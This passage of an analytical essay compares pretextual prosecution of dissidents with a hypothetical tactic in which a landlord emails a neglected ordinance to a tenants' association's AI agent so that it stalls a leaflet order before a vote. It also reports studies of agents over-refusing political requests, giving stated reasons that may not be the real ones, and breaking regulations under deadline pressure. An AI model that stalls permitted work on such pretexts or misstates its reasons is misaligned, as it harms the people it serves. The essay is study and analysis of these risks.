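The two men never defended the case, so Google didn't have to prove its account at trial, but getting the order still took more than ten months. A small T-shirt shop would have found it much harder to identify the men, let alone sue them. The order may also do little to stop people in another country who were already using false names. Techdirt complained in *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) that section 512(f) has "no real teeth".

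### From websites to AI agents

The businesses that the tenants' association depends on are in much the same position as a video site. A print shop, for example, also loses little by turning a customer away. No statute rewards the shop for refusing, the way section 512 rewards a site for removing a video, but the shop hardly needs one because it is generally free to decline an order.

The association's own agent has less reason than a video site to give way. It works for the association, and the landlord's ordinance carries a fine of $25, while copyright damages can reach $150,000. Video sites defer to copyright notices largely because copyright owners do sue. But a law-following agent can be cautious without any such threat, so it might defer to a claim that a video site's lawyers would reject.

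Urban and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which copyright owners automated their notices, some services automated their responses to keep up, and human review of most claims disappeared. Landlords and competitors could similarly use language models to search for laws and write their emails, while the organisations they target leave the replies to agents.

However, AI also makes legal claims easier to check, which works against denial-of-service. A video site usually can't tell whether a user has a licence, and finding out takes a person's time. The association's agent already has the association's files and can read the ordinance and the related court decisions in minutes. If agents become good at this, the landlord will lose much of his advantage. He could still cause delay and expense where the association relies on people, such as a treasurer who answers only on Sundays or a lawyer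 who charges by the hour.

The remaining delay may be enough for someone who wants to obstruct. Lenz got her video back and Google restored its advertiser's pages, but Lenz and the advertiser had already lost weeks.

The comparison is weakest for selective citation, which relies on true claims. Section 512(f) punishes lies like those the men in Google's case told. The landlord's ordinance is real and the association has no licence, so a penalty for false claims wouldn't apply to him, however strictly courts enforced it. The error rates don't measure his kind of abuse either. If a film studio had ignored a thousand infringing fan videos and requested the removal of only the one by its harshest critic, Urban and colleagues would have counted that request as valid.

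A closer parallel is a 2004 case that the Ninth Circuit discusses in *Lenz*. Diebold, a maker of voting machines, sent takedown letters about internal emails that embarrassed it, but never sued anyone it accused. The trial court thought this strongly suggested that Diebold had used the law "as a sword to suppress publication of embarrassing content", but Diebold lost because it had knowingly misrepresented its claim. Copyright law is also far from neglected, with owners sending billions of requests a year, so none of these cases shows what happens when someone revives a rule that officials have stopped enforcing.

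Takedown abuse also leaves a record. A copyright notice includes a signature and contact details, and a site that removes a user's material has to tell the user. Researchers can study these notices largely because Google began sending them to a public archive in 2002, after the Church of Scientology had used notices to get a critic's pages removed from Google's search results. An AI agent may instead encounter a legal claim partway through an email, from a sender who has not sworn to anything. No law requires the agent to notify the person it works for or offer them anything like a counter-notice. If the agent drops a task because of the email, there may be no record of it unless the developer or the agent's owner has decided to keep one.

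## Pretextual prosecution of dissidents and rivals

Governments used minor or neglected laws against people they wanted to stop long before AI agents existed, and courts have spent decades trying to decide when this is an abuse. In a pretextual prosecution, the stated charge is not the real reason for pursuing the defendant. The defendant may well be guilty, but the prosecutor would not have brought the case without some other motive.

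*Al Capone's Revenge* (Richman and Stuntz, 2005) defines pretextual prosecution more narrowly, as cases in which prosecutors suspect someone of one crime and charge a separate, lesser one. This describes Al Capone, the Chicago gangster whom federal prosecutors convicted of tax offences because they couldn't prove anything worse. It excludes people whom the government targets for something legal, such as leading a boycott or running for office. The difference matters because the government had no need to hide its reason for pursuing Capone.

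People often disagree about whether a law is a pretext. In *American Gangsters*, Levin (2013) contrasts two views of conspiracy laws. The Roman consul Cicero valued them as a weapon against threats to public order. Clarence Darrow, the lawyer who defended the American union leader Eugene Debs, thought they were a pretext for attacking dissidents.

Selective prosecution singles out a defendant for an improper reason, such as race or political opinion, while others who did the same thing go free. It differs from vindictive prosecution, which punishes a defendant for using a legal right. In *Blackledge v. Perry* (1974), a North Carolina prisoner appealed against a misdemeanour assault conviction, and the prosecutor then charged him with a felony over the same fight. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated his right to due process.

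Capone's prosecution was pretextual but probably neither selective nor vindictive. Prosecutors also brought tax charges against several of his associates, and nobody was punishing him for using a legal right. American courts accept selective and vindictive prosecution as defences, but not pretext alone. The Supreme Court held in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that police may stop a car for a real traffic violation even if they only want to look for drugs.

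### Martin Luther King's tax returns

Martin Luther King Jr. had become famous for leading a boycott of segregated buses in Montgomery, Alabama. On 12 February 1960 a grand jury there indicted him on two counts of perjury. The King Institute's *Alabama grand jury indicts King on perjury for falsifying tax returns* links the charges to his returns for 1956 and 1958. According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, state auditors claimed the month before the indictment that he had failed to report money received on behalf of two civil rights organisations and still owed more than $1,700.

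Alabama charged Martin Luther King Jr. with a felony, swearing to a false tax return, when it could simply have sent him a bill. The podcast Tax Chats, which interviewed Edgar Dyer about his article on the trial, describes King as the only person ever tried for perjury over Alabama state income taxes. The law was real, but the state almost never used it this way, and it did so against the most prominent civil rights leader in the South. That is suspicious even without a document in which an official admits the motive.

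The trial opened on 25 May. King's lawyers argued that the indictment was vague and that reimbursed expenses were not taxable income. According to the notes to King's *Statement on Perjury Acquittal* (1960), an all-white jury acquitted him after three hours and forty-three minutes. His lawyer Fred Gray later said that no one would have predicted the acquittal.

The newspaper columnist Galloway (2017) suspects that the jury acquitted King because white Alabama men hated the tax man even more than integration. If so, the state may have picked the wrong pretext, since jurors who filed tax returns could imagine being prosecuted themselves. The weakness of the evidence could also explain the acquittal, alone or together with this hostility. The jury only had to decide whether the state had proved perjury, so it could acquit King without deciding why the state had charged him.

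The tax case against King ended in acquittal after three months, but it helped to produce four years of litigation. To pay for his defence, King's supporters had bought a fundraising advertisement in *The New York Times*. As King Institute's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan, 376 U.S. 254* recounts, Alabama officials then sued several black ministers whose names appeared on it. A jury awarded one official $500,000 against the newspaper and four of the ministers, and the Supreme Court did not overturn the award until 1964.

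### Khodorkovsky, Navalny and Article 18

The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict some rights for particular purposes. For example, police may detain someone they reasonably suspect of a crime. Article 18 forbids governments from using those restrictions for any other purpose, and doing so is a violation in its own right.

Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man and funded opposition parties when police arrested him in October 2003. Russian courts convicted him of fraud and tax evasion, and a state company took over most of his oil business. In *Khodorkovskiy v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that his case might raise suspicions about the authorities' real intent. But it required "incontrovertible and direct proof" of bad faith, which few defendants could obtain.

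He lost on Article 18 again in 2013, although the court found that Russia had violated several of his other rights. The court was prepared to believe that some officials had their own reasons for wanting him prosecuted, but it found that the accusations were serious and had a "healthy core". An improper motive somewhere in the government was therefore not enough to establish a violation of Article 18 if the state also had a genuine case.

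The court made the test easier to meet in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), which concerned a former prime minister. If a government had both a proper and an improper purpose, the court now asks which was predominant, and it accepts circumstantial evidence.

Alexei Navalny, the best-known opponent of Vladimir Putin, benefited from this change. Between 2012 and 2014, police arrested him seven times at or near public gatherings, mostly for minor breaches of the rules on demonstrations. In *Navalnyy v. Russia* (2018), the court concentrated on two of the arrests. In one, he was walking away from a series of one-person protests with a group of people behind him, and the police treated this as an illegal march. In the other, he was standing in a crowd outside a courthouse. The court found that the official reasons had become less plausible with each arrest, while Russia was tightening its protest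 laws. It concluded that the predominant purpose of the two arrests was to suppress political pluralism.

Trivial charges made the improper purpose easier to prove. A government has an obvious reason to prosecute a large fraud, whoever committed it, but hardly any reason to keep arresting a man for how he walks down a street. The number of arrests also mattered, because if the police had arrested Navalny only once, he would have found it much harder to show that they had any aim beyond enforcing the rules.

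Article 18 did not help Navalny with the charges that carried long sentences. In *Navalnyy and Ofitserov v. Russia* (2016), the court found that Russian judges had convicted him of embezzlement for what looked like ordinary commerce, after an unfair trial. It refused to consider whether the prosecution was political, because Article 18 applies only where the Convention permits restrictions on a right, and the court held that the right to a fair trial, as it applied in his case, allowed none. He died in an Arctic prison in February 2024.

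### What it cost to convict Al Capone

Al Capone's case is the strongest example in favor of pretextual prosecution. Witnesses to his other crimes were afraid to testify, but his spending showed he had a large income, and he had filed no tax returns. In October 1931 a jury convicted him on five tax counts, and the judge sentenced him to eleven years in prison. He had in fact broken the tax laws, and the government's hidden aim was to stop a murderous business.

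Richman and Stuntz think pretextual convictions harm the public even when the defendant deserves no sympathy. Capone's tax conviction gave other gangsters a reason to file their tax returns, but did less to deter murder than a murder conviction would have. Such convictions also make it harder for voters to judge whether prosecutors are doing their jobs. If prosecutors charge a suspected terrorist with lying on an immigration form, outsiders can't tell whether the government has prevented an attack or jailed a harmless man. *Al Capone's Revenge* argues that most writing on pretext focuses on fairness to the defendant and neglects this public interest in honest charges.

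The essay also tries to explain why the practice is much more common among federal prosecutors than local ones. Local prosecutors have to deal with murders and robberies, and voters can see whether the murderers go to prison. Federal prosecutors have a vast criminal code and few crimes that they must prosecute, so if they cannot prove the crime they suspect, they can look for a different one to charge.

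These costs are spread thinly across the public and are hard to measure, whereas Capone harmed particular people. The argument doesn't show that prosecutors should have left him alone. It is more persuasive as a warning that when officials regularly charge suspected gangsters and terrorists with minor offences, a minor charge against a political opponent looks less unusual.

### Why American defendants seldom win

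A defendant who alleges selective prosecution needs evidence about people whom the government did not prosecute, and much of that evidence is in the government's files. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants in Los Angeles facing crack cocaine charges said that federal prosecutors had selected them because they were black. Their lawyers showed that the defendant was black in all 24 such cases that the public defender's office had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough even to obtain the prosecutors' records. The defendants first needed some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of other races but had not.

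It is hard to tell from the 24 cases whether prosecutors chose defendants fairly without knowing who else was committing the offence. The Court cited figures showing that more than 90% of the people sentenced for federal crack offences in 1994 were black. If prosecutors had picked 24 people at random from a group that was 90% black, the chance that all 24 were black would be 0.9^24, or about 8%. If the group was 60% black, the chance would be about 1 in 210,000. But the 90% figure describes people whom prosecutors had already chosen to charge, so it cannot be used to determine whether they chose fairly.

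*Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) is the classic example of a successful claim. A San Francisco ordinance required anyone running a laundry in a wooden building to get permission from the city's supervisors. They refused it to about 200 Chinese applicants and granted it to all but one of about 80 others. The ordinance looked like a fire safety rule, but the city had a record of everyone it had treated better.

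Dissidents also tend to draw attention to their own offences. David Wayte refused to register for the military draft and wrote to officials to tell them so. An estimated 674,000 men had failed to register, and the government prosecuted only a handful, all of whom had reported themselves or been reported by others. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld this policy. The government knew the policy would mostly catch vocal opponents of the draft, but the Court required proof that the government had chosen it for that reason.

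People can also sue officials for retaliating against their speech, but such a suit usually fails if there was probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the person had committed a crime. The Court applied this rule to arrests in *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), with an exception for plaintiffs who have objective evidence that police normally don't arrest people for the same conduct. Chief Justice John Roberts gave the example of a critic of the police who is arrested for jaywalking at a crossing where jaywalking is common but rarely leads to arrest. Of the American rules discussed here, this exception comes closest to recognising the abuse of rarely enforced laws.

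*Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024) made the exception somewhat more useful. Sylvia Gonzalez, a 72-year-old councillor in a small Texas city, had backed a petition to remove the city manager. After a council meeting, the petition turned up in her binder. She said she had picked it up by mistake, but an investigator obtained a warrant for her arrest under a law against tampering with government records. She spent a day in jail before prosecutors dropped the charge.

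Gonzalez could not find another councillor who had put a petition in a binder without being arrested, so the appeals court ruled against her. But she had reviewed ten years of local cases under the statute, including 215 felony indictments. Most involved things like forged identity documents, and none resembled her case. The Supreme Court held that courts could consider this kind of evidence and sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether she had shown enough. Others could use the same method to prove that officials have used an ordinary law in an unusual way, but few people under arrest have the time or money to review a decade of cases.

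A successful suit can bring damages from some officials, but prosecutors have absolute immunity for their decisions to bring charges.

### The New York cases against Donald Trump

Donald Trump's supporters had made many of these complaints before he returned to office in 2025. In April 2023 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, a Democrat, charged Trump with 34 counts of falsifying business records. The records disguised Trump's reimbursement of his lawyer, Michael Cohen, who had paid the actress Stormy Daniels $130,000 before the 2016 election to keep quiet about an alleged affair. A jury convicted Trump on every count in May 2024. The judge, Juan Merchan, imposed no punishment, and Trump appealed the conviction.

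Falsifying business records is normally a misdemeanour in New York, and the time limit for charging it as one had passed. It becomes a felony if the defendant intended to commit or conceal another crime. For the other crime, Bragg relied on a state election law that bans conspiring to promote a candidate by "unlawful means" and is seldom used in criminal cases. The unlawful means could be breaches of federal campaign finance law, tax violations or the falsification of other records, and the jurors did not have to agree on which.

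Elie Honig, a former prosecutor, wrote in *New York* magazine's *Prosecutors Got Trump — But They Contorted the Law* (2024) that the charges were obscure and almost unprecedented, and that no state prosecutor had ever used federal election law in this way. Neither federal prosecutors nor Bragg's predecessor had charged Trump over the payments. While running for office, Bragg had talked about his record of suing Trump.

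Bragg's defenders reply that his office routinely charges people with falsifying business records, and that Cohen had gone to prison partly for his role in the same payment. Before the trial, Merchan rejected Trump's claim of selective prosecution. The claim was hard to test because no other presidential candidate had been caught doing the same thing in Manhattan. The combination of laws was unusual, which is some evidence of selectivity, but the unusual facts of the case could also explain it.

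Letitia James, New York's attorney general and also a Democrat, called Trump an illegitimate president when she ran for the post in 2018 and promised to investigate his property dealings. In 2022 she sued him for civil fraud under a state law that lets the attorney general act against persistent fraud without proving that anyone lost money. The evidence included statements that listed his apartment at three times its actual size. In February 2024 the trial judge ordered Trump and his co-defendants to pay more than $450 million, including interest.

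The month before, the Associated Press had reviewed nearly seventy years of cases under the same law and found no other large business that had faced a shutdown in a case without obvious victims and major losses. The judge then backed away from dissolving Trump's companies, but the AP's comparison resembles the survey that later helped Gonzalez.

In August 2025 a state appeals court threw out the financial penalty as excessive but left the finding of fraud in place, though its five judges disagreed sharply about the case. One of them, David Friedman, wrote that James had been pursuing "political hygiene" and wanted to derail Trump's career. Trump's statements about his property were false, but it is hard to believe that an attorney general would have spent years on the same statements by a politically unimportant developer who had repaid his banks.

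### The cases against James Comey and Letitia James

Trump signed an executive order on his first day back in office to end what he called the "weaponization" of prosecutors' power, and his administration has presented its later cases as holding powerful people to account. In September 2025 he publicly demanded that his attorney general, Pam Bondi, act against his adversaries, naming Letitia James and James Comey, the FBI director he had fired in 2017 (Goudsward, 2026, *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases*). Within three weeks the Justice Department had indicted both.

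The department accused Comey of lying to Congress about whether he had authorised leaks to journalists. It accused James of bank fraud, saying she had misrepresented how she would use a house in Virginia and gained about $19,000 from better loan terms. Both denied wrongdoing and said the prosecutions were vindictive. In Comey's case, the department replied that Trump's posts expressed a belief that Comey had committed crimes, and that this did not prove a vindictive motive.

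The courts never decided who was right, because Judge Cameron Currie dismissed both cases in November 2025 after ruling that Bondi had unlawfully appointed the prosecutor, Lindsey Halligan. Halligan, who had been Trump's personal lawyer and had never worked as a prosecutor before, had obtained both indictments by herself. The department appealed, arguing that the ruling would wrongly limit an attorney general's power to fill vacancies. According to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*, two of the three appeal judges seemed to agree with Currie at a hearing in September 2026.

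Investigators in New York ran into a similar obstacle. John Sarcone, the acting federal prosecutor in Albany, had subpoenaed James's office for information about her cases against Trump and the National Rifle Association (Hausmann, 2026, *Acting U.S. attorney was serving illegally when he subpoenaed Letitia James*). In August 2026 an appeals court found that he too was serving unlawfully at the time (CBS News, 2026, *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed*).

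By then prosecutors had charged Comey again, this time over a photograph he posted in May 2025 of seashells arranged to read "86 47". "86" is slang for getting rid of something, and Trump is the 47th president. Prosecutors call the picture a threat against Trump, and a grand jury in North Carolina indicted Comey on two felony counts in April 2026. Comey deleted the post soon after publishing it and says he didn't know some people associated the numbers with violence. His lawyers have argued that the post was political speech (Associated Press, *Comey says seashells post was political speech*, 2026) and have asked the judge to dismiss the case as vindictive (Law360, *Comey Rips '86 47' Case, Says Warrants 'Misstated Facts'*). Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*, find the prosecution comical but think it may well go to trial.

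In October 2026 the department brought another case against Comey, alleging that he had illegally passed on classified information in 2016 by directing staff to correct a reporter's understanding of a story about Yahoo and government surveillance. ABC News' *Attorneys for James Comey return to court to fight DOJ's efforts* (2026) describes this as the third known attempt to charge him in 13 months. The department filed the accusation without going to a grand jury.

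The case against Comey may fail because it was brought too late. Goldsmith (2026), in *DOJ's Third Effort to Get Comey Is Another Loser*, points out that the law requires an indictment within ten years of the offence, and the Justice Department had none when that period ended. He adds that two sets of prosecutors in Trump's first term looked at the matter and declined to bring charges. But Judge Trevor McFadden, a Trump appointee, questioned Comey's lawyers hard at a hearing on 30 October. Deese (2026), in *Judge grills Comey lawyers on dismissal bid*, reports that the department said later conduct might allow the case to proceed.

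The three accusations against Comey span almost a decade and concern Senate testimony, a holiday photograph and a newspaper article. This looks a lot like the abuse Jackson warned of, picking the man first and then searching for an offence. The department maintains that Comey committed three unrelated crimes, which is possible, but the president's public demand makes that explanation harder to accept.

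### Grand juries and judges who refused

A federal felony case normally needs the approval of a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear only the prosecution's side. The jurors need to find only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial, so refusals used to be extremely rare. In 2010, federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and the Justice Department recorded only 11 in which a grand jury refused to indict.

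Grand jury refusals to indict have become much more common in political cases. The grand jury that first indicted Comey rejected one of the three proposed counts. After Currie dismissed the case against James, two Virginia grand juries declined to re-indict her in December 2025. In February 2026 a Washington grand jury refused to indict Democratic members of Congress who had told soldiers in a video that they could refuse illegal orders.

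Cassidy Hutchinson's case followed in October. She had worked in Trump's first White House and testified in 2022 about his behaviour during the attack on the Capitol. Prosecutors sought to indict her over that testimony, parts of which other people disputed, but a Washington grand jury refused. Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) attributes the refusals to politically motivated cases with too little evidence. Jurors' bias against Trump may not fully explain them. He won less than 7% of Washington's vote in 2024, but the city's grand juries had almost always approved charges before, and bias is a weaker explanation in Virginia.

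Some judges have addressed motive directly. In Minnesota, the department subpoenaed Governor Tim Walz and other officials who opposed a surge of federal immigration enforcement. It said it was investigating whether they had conspired to obstruct federal agents. In June 2026 a judge threw out the subpoenas. His order, quoted in States United Democracy Center's *Sharing the Facts About Politicized Federal Prosecutions*, described them as part of a campaign to coerce the officials into helping with that enforcement.

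On 2 November 2026, Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui dismissed a complaint against two former FBI officials whom the Justice Department had accused of lying to Congress about investigations of Hunter Biden. Associated Press' *Judge cites 'weaponization' in tossing charges for ex-FBI agents accused of lying* (2026) reports that he blamed the weaponization of Trump's Justice Department. Lucas's *Judge accuses DOJ of 'weaponization,' tosses case against ex-FBI officials* (2026) reports that the mistakes and haste in the case also troubled him.

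But most of the failures since 2025 did not require anyone to prove a pretext. Currie's ruling was about how a prosecutor was appointed, Comey's best argument in the Yahoo case is about a deadline, and grand jurors don't give reasons for their decisions. A more careful administration could have appointed its prosecutors properly, met its deadlines and chosen targets who had clearly broken some minor law, which would have left American courts with far fewer grounds for stopping the prosecutions.

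Protect Democracy, an advocacy group critical of the administration, has tried to distinguish retaliation from law enforcement. In *Tracking retaliatory use of arrests, prosecutions, and investigations by the Trump administration*, Allen (2026) looks for signs of political interference, such as public threats by officials or the removal of prosecutors who object. Allen also considers whether the evidence is credible and whether the government treats similar people the same way. Where there is no direct evidence of interference, Allen considers whether the target opposes the administration and whether the timing fits an election or a legal dispute. These last signs are weak by themselves, since an active politician is nearly always close to an election or a legal dispute. Under the same tests, James's campaign promises in New York would count against her, while the falsity of Trump's financial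 statements would count in her favour.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government can punish a critic without charging anybody with a crime. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage and spying. A company with that label can lose government business even if it has broken no law.

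Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached conflicting results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October the company sought a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

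The government's reason has some basis, since a military that depends on a model has cause to worry about who can change it. But every AI developer can influence its own models, so that alone doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The government could argue that Anthropic was more likely to interfere because only Anthropic had tried to limit how the military used its product. That argument would make the designation more rational, but it would also tie the designation directly to Anthropic's position in the dispute, which the California court held the government could not punish.

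## How obstruction through AI differs from pretextual prosecution

A prosecutor who charges a critic under a neglected law and a landlord who emails a neglected law to an AI agent have both chosen their target before choosing the law. But they need cooperation from different people, and they do different kinds of damage.

| | Pretextual prosecution | Obstruction through an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
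| Who can start it | Police and prosecutors | Anyone who can get a message to the agent |
| Cost per target | Weeks or months of officials' time | A few minutes, or less with software |
| Timing | Usually after the target has acted, then months or years in court | Before the target acts, sometimes within minutes |
| Proof required | Probable cause to charge, proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Whatever persuades the agent |
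| Who can say no | Other officials, grand juries, judges, trial juries | The agent, or the person it works for if they find out in time |
| Visibility | A public charge and a court record | Perhaps only a line in the agent's logs |
| Severity | Prison, fines, legal bills, a ruined reputation | A late or abandoned task, sometimes a lost account |
| Remedy | Dismissal, acquittal or appeal, and rarely damages | Overruling the agent, replacing it or doing the work by hand |

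Pretextual prosecution is far more severe than obstruction through AI. An AI agent's refusal to order leaflets doesn't send anyone to prison, whereas Russia imprisoned Mikhail Khodorkovsky and a state company took over most of his oil business. Even a failed prosecution can do lasting harm, as the one against Martin Luther King Jr. did. In most other respects, though, obstructing someone by writing to an AI agent is easier than prosecuting them.

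### A prosecution and a two-day stall

Suppose the tenants' association plans to vote on a rent strike on Saturday. Its rules require thirty of the sixty households to attend, and most households learn about meetings from a leaflet. The association's agent is due to order the leaflets on Thursday.

In one version of the story, the mayor, a friend of the landlord, gets the city attorney to charge the treasurer under the 1931 handbill ordinance. She receives the summons on Thursday and spends the evening calling lawyers. But the leaflets still go out and the meeting takes place, and the summons may even bring more people to it. Over the next five months, she attends three hearings and pays a lawyer $3,000. The judge throws out the leaflet charge as unconstitutional and fines her $25 for collecting dues. A reporter asks the city attorney when anyone last faced this charge.

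In the other version, the landlord emails the ordinance to the agent on Thursday morning. The agent holds the order and asks the treasurer what to do. She is travelling for work and doesn't see the question until Saturday morning, when she tells the agent to go ahead. By then the leaflets can't arrive before Monday. Nineteen households turn up, too few for a vote. Nobody has paid a fine or hired a lawyer, and nobody outside the association hears about it.

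The treasurer would much prefer the second version, but so would the landlord if he only wants to prevent the vote.

He does depend on timing. A two-day delay would not have harmed the association if the meeting had been three weeks away. A prosecution can do harm at any time, and it may discourage other tenants from serving on the committee for years.

### No hearing and no test case

A prosecution needs several people to cooperate, and some of them can stop it, as American grand juries and judges have done in a number of political cases since 2025. The landlord needs to influence only the agent, and he doesn't have to convince it that the association is guilty. He succeeds if the agent is unsure enough to ask a question and the answer comes too late.

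Courts also have settled rules about who must prove what. In a criminal case, the city attorney has to prove the treasurer's guilt. An AI agent applies whatever standard its developer has given it, which might require the association to show that its leaflets are legal.

When an agent refuses, the treasurer also loses the chance to contest the law. In 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Georgia city's rule against handing out literature without permission, after Alma Lovell, a Jehovah's Witness, appealed her conviction for breaking it. If an AI agent had declined to print her pamphlets, she would have had no conviction to appeal, and the rule might have stayed in force.

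Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, raises a related worry that AI agents enforcing the law could end civil disobedience if they find and punish even the smallest violation. People who want to challenge a law might then face penalties before a court hears them. Kolt is describing enforcers much more capable than a tenants' paperwork agent. But an agent's refusal can have a similar effect without any enforcer, because if the law isn't broken, it isn't tested in court.

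Refusals are also much harder to study than prosecutions. Sylvia Gonzalez could review ten years of charges in Texas because courts keep records. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) points out that people can find and count the posts a social network deletes, but only the user sees an AI system's refusal. If the landlord had sent the same email to tenants' groups in four of his buildings and to no other associations, none of the groups would know that the others had received it.

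The explanation that comes with a refusal may not reveal the real reason either. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and their leaders. Some models refused to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping, citing a policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. A prosecutor has to name the statute in the charge, but an agent could invent a reason for refusing and leave the treasurer unaware that her landlord had written to it.

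### Does AI make selective use of law worse?

The argument that it does has five premises:

1. A hostile person can find a usable law against most targets.
2. AI makes the search cheap.
3. Law-following agents defer to a law once somebody cites it.
4. Targets depend on those agents.
5. Nobody reviews a refusal before it does harm.

If all five are true, people who could never have started a prosecution can use neglected laws to stop other people's work.

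The breadth of the written law, which Jackson and Stuntz both described, supports the premise that a usable law can be found. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a line from *Over Ruled*, a 2024 book by Justice Neil Gorsuch and Janie Nitze, that too much law "amounts to no law at all", because when offences cover everyone, their application depends on the will of those who enforce them.

But an agent has little reason to stop ordering leaflets because a fire extinguisher is missing. The earlier estimate gave the landlord a 99.3% chance of finding some violation among 5,000 provisions. If only one violation in ten involves a task worth stopping, his chance of finding one of those is about 39% (1 − 0.9999^5000).

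The association could also look for its own violations first, using its agent to read the city code, file overdue reports and apply for licences. This work would be tedious for a volunteer but easy for software. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues expect a similar benefit for society. If officials can trust AI agents to obey the law, they have less reason to investigate people and fewer opportunities to misuse what they find. Law-following agents might therefore leave prosecutors, as well as landlords, with fewer violations to choose from. None of this would help with rules people can't realistically follow, such as a requirement for a licence that the clerk stopped issuing decades ago.

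The targeted association can also search for laws easily, including ones that the landlord breaks. A landlord with forty buildings probably violates more housing rules than a group that prints leaflets, so the risk of retaliation might deter him. However, he could write anonymously, and he needs to find only one usable law among all those the association has to comply with.

Obstruction through AI takes little effort per target, which matters most when there are many targets. Suppose, using invented figures, that a city attorney has time for five pretextual cases a year and that three of them silence their targets. If a landlords' federation emails the AI agents of 1,000 tenants' groups and succeeds against only 2% of them, it stops 20 groups.

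Looking up ordinances and writing truthful letters is lawful, so an AI agent that only follows the law would have no reason to refuse to help the landlord unless he went further, for example by demanding money to keep quiet. A developer could add an ethical rule against helping people harass their tenants, but the landlord could probably get around it by asking which permits a neighbourhood association needs, since a conscientious treasurer would ask the same question.

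Current AI agents often don't defer to the law. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, researchers tested purchasing agents under a regulation that required them to buy from certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When an agent's instructions described enforcement as weak and the user cited an urgent deadline, each of the twelve models obeyed the regulation in at most 9% of runs. Adding an instruction to follow every applicable law, whatever the user asked, brought one model back to 100%, while the other eleven stayed at 45% or below.

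The treasurer has a real deadline and the ordinance is weakly enforced, so she could probably get her leaflets from most of these models just by mentioning Saturday's meeting. The regulation in the experiment also came from the company's own legal department, which should influence an agent more than a landlord does.

But the same experiments suggest ways to restore deference. When a user asked an agent that had broken the rule to double-check its answer, the agent often switched to a certified supplier. News of a fine against another company had a larger effect on some models. Where enforcement was otherwise weak, it raised compliance from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. A hostile official could therefore combine pretextual prosecution with obstruction through AI, by prosecuting one association and making sure other associations' agents hear about it.

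Developers presumably also want their agents to follow the law more reliably. An agent that stops ignoring an environmental regulation when a buyer is in a hurry may also stop ignoring the 1931 ordinance, unless it has learned to tell the two apart.

Capable models might learn to do that. An agent that notices the age of the ordinance, the landlord's interest and the approaching vote has good reason to be suspicious. It would still have to act on that suspicion, and the models in *Blind Refusal* often declined to help even after discussing what was wrong with a rule.

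Some models seem to refuse requests because of laws that don't apply to the user. The Oversight Board sent its requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States. The models refused 34% of requests to criticise governments and leaders in countries that restrict speech, and 14% in countries that permit it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand and mentioned lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch. The Board couldn't determine what caused the difference in refusal rates, and it warns that a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to why it refused.

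Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer may make its model too cautious if regulators can punish the developer for what the model writes but not for what it refuses to write. Authoritarian governments often tolerate criticism because it helps them find problems, but a developer gets no such benefit from allowing it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Chinese-developed models were more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. The models were especially reluctant to help people organise, even in peaceful support of the government. The experiments can't show whether regulation caused this, but the pattern resembles the gap between written law and applied law. A developer can train a model to follow a prohibition much more easily than it can teach the model officials' judgment about when to ignore it.

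Dependence on the AI is probably the weakest premise for a small tenants' association, because its treasurer can take the file to a copy shop or switch to a more permissive model. A company that has replaced its payroll department with agents would find it much harder to pay everyone by hand on short notice.

Switching products may also help less than people would expect from the number on sale. Kolt expects the agents that write and interpret law to run on a handful of base models, so agents that look different may behave alike. The same could be true of agents that print leaflets. If the treasurer moves to a new app that runs on the same model, she may get the same refusal.

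The target of the obstruction is usually the agent's boss, and so can review its refusal. A treasurer, for example, can read the agent's question and tell it to go ahead, whereas a defendant can't tell a prosecutor to drop the charges. This makes many attacks on a target's own agent little more than a nuisance.

She loses this advantage if she learns about the problem too late, or if the developer doesn't let users overrule the agent on legal questions. She also lacks it with the agents of her bank or her printer, because those businesses have little reason to look into a small customer's complaint. The fifth premise is therefore too broad and should be narrowed to the claim that some refusals won't be reviewed in time by anyone with both the power and the motive to help.

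The other premises need similar qualifications, but an attacker doesn't need them to be true of everyone. He can choose a target with a deadline, a clear technical violation and an agent it can't easily replace. The narrower argument applies mainly to people who are already disorganised or short of time, and a well-run company with a legal department is at much less risk.

### How law-following AI restrains governments

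O'Keefe and colleagues have a strong argument that law-following, which the comparison has so far treated mainly as a weakness, also protects against the officials who bring pretextual prosecutions.

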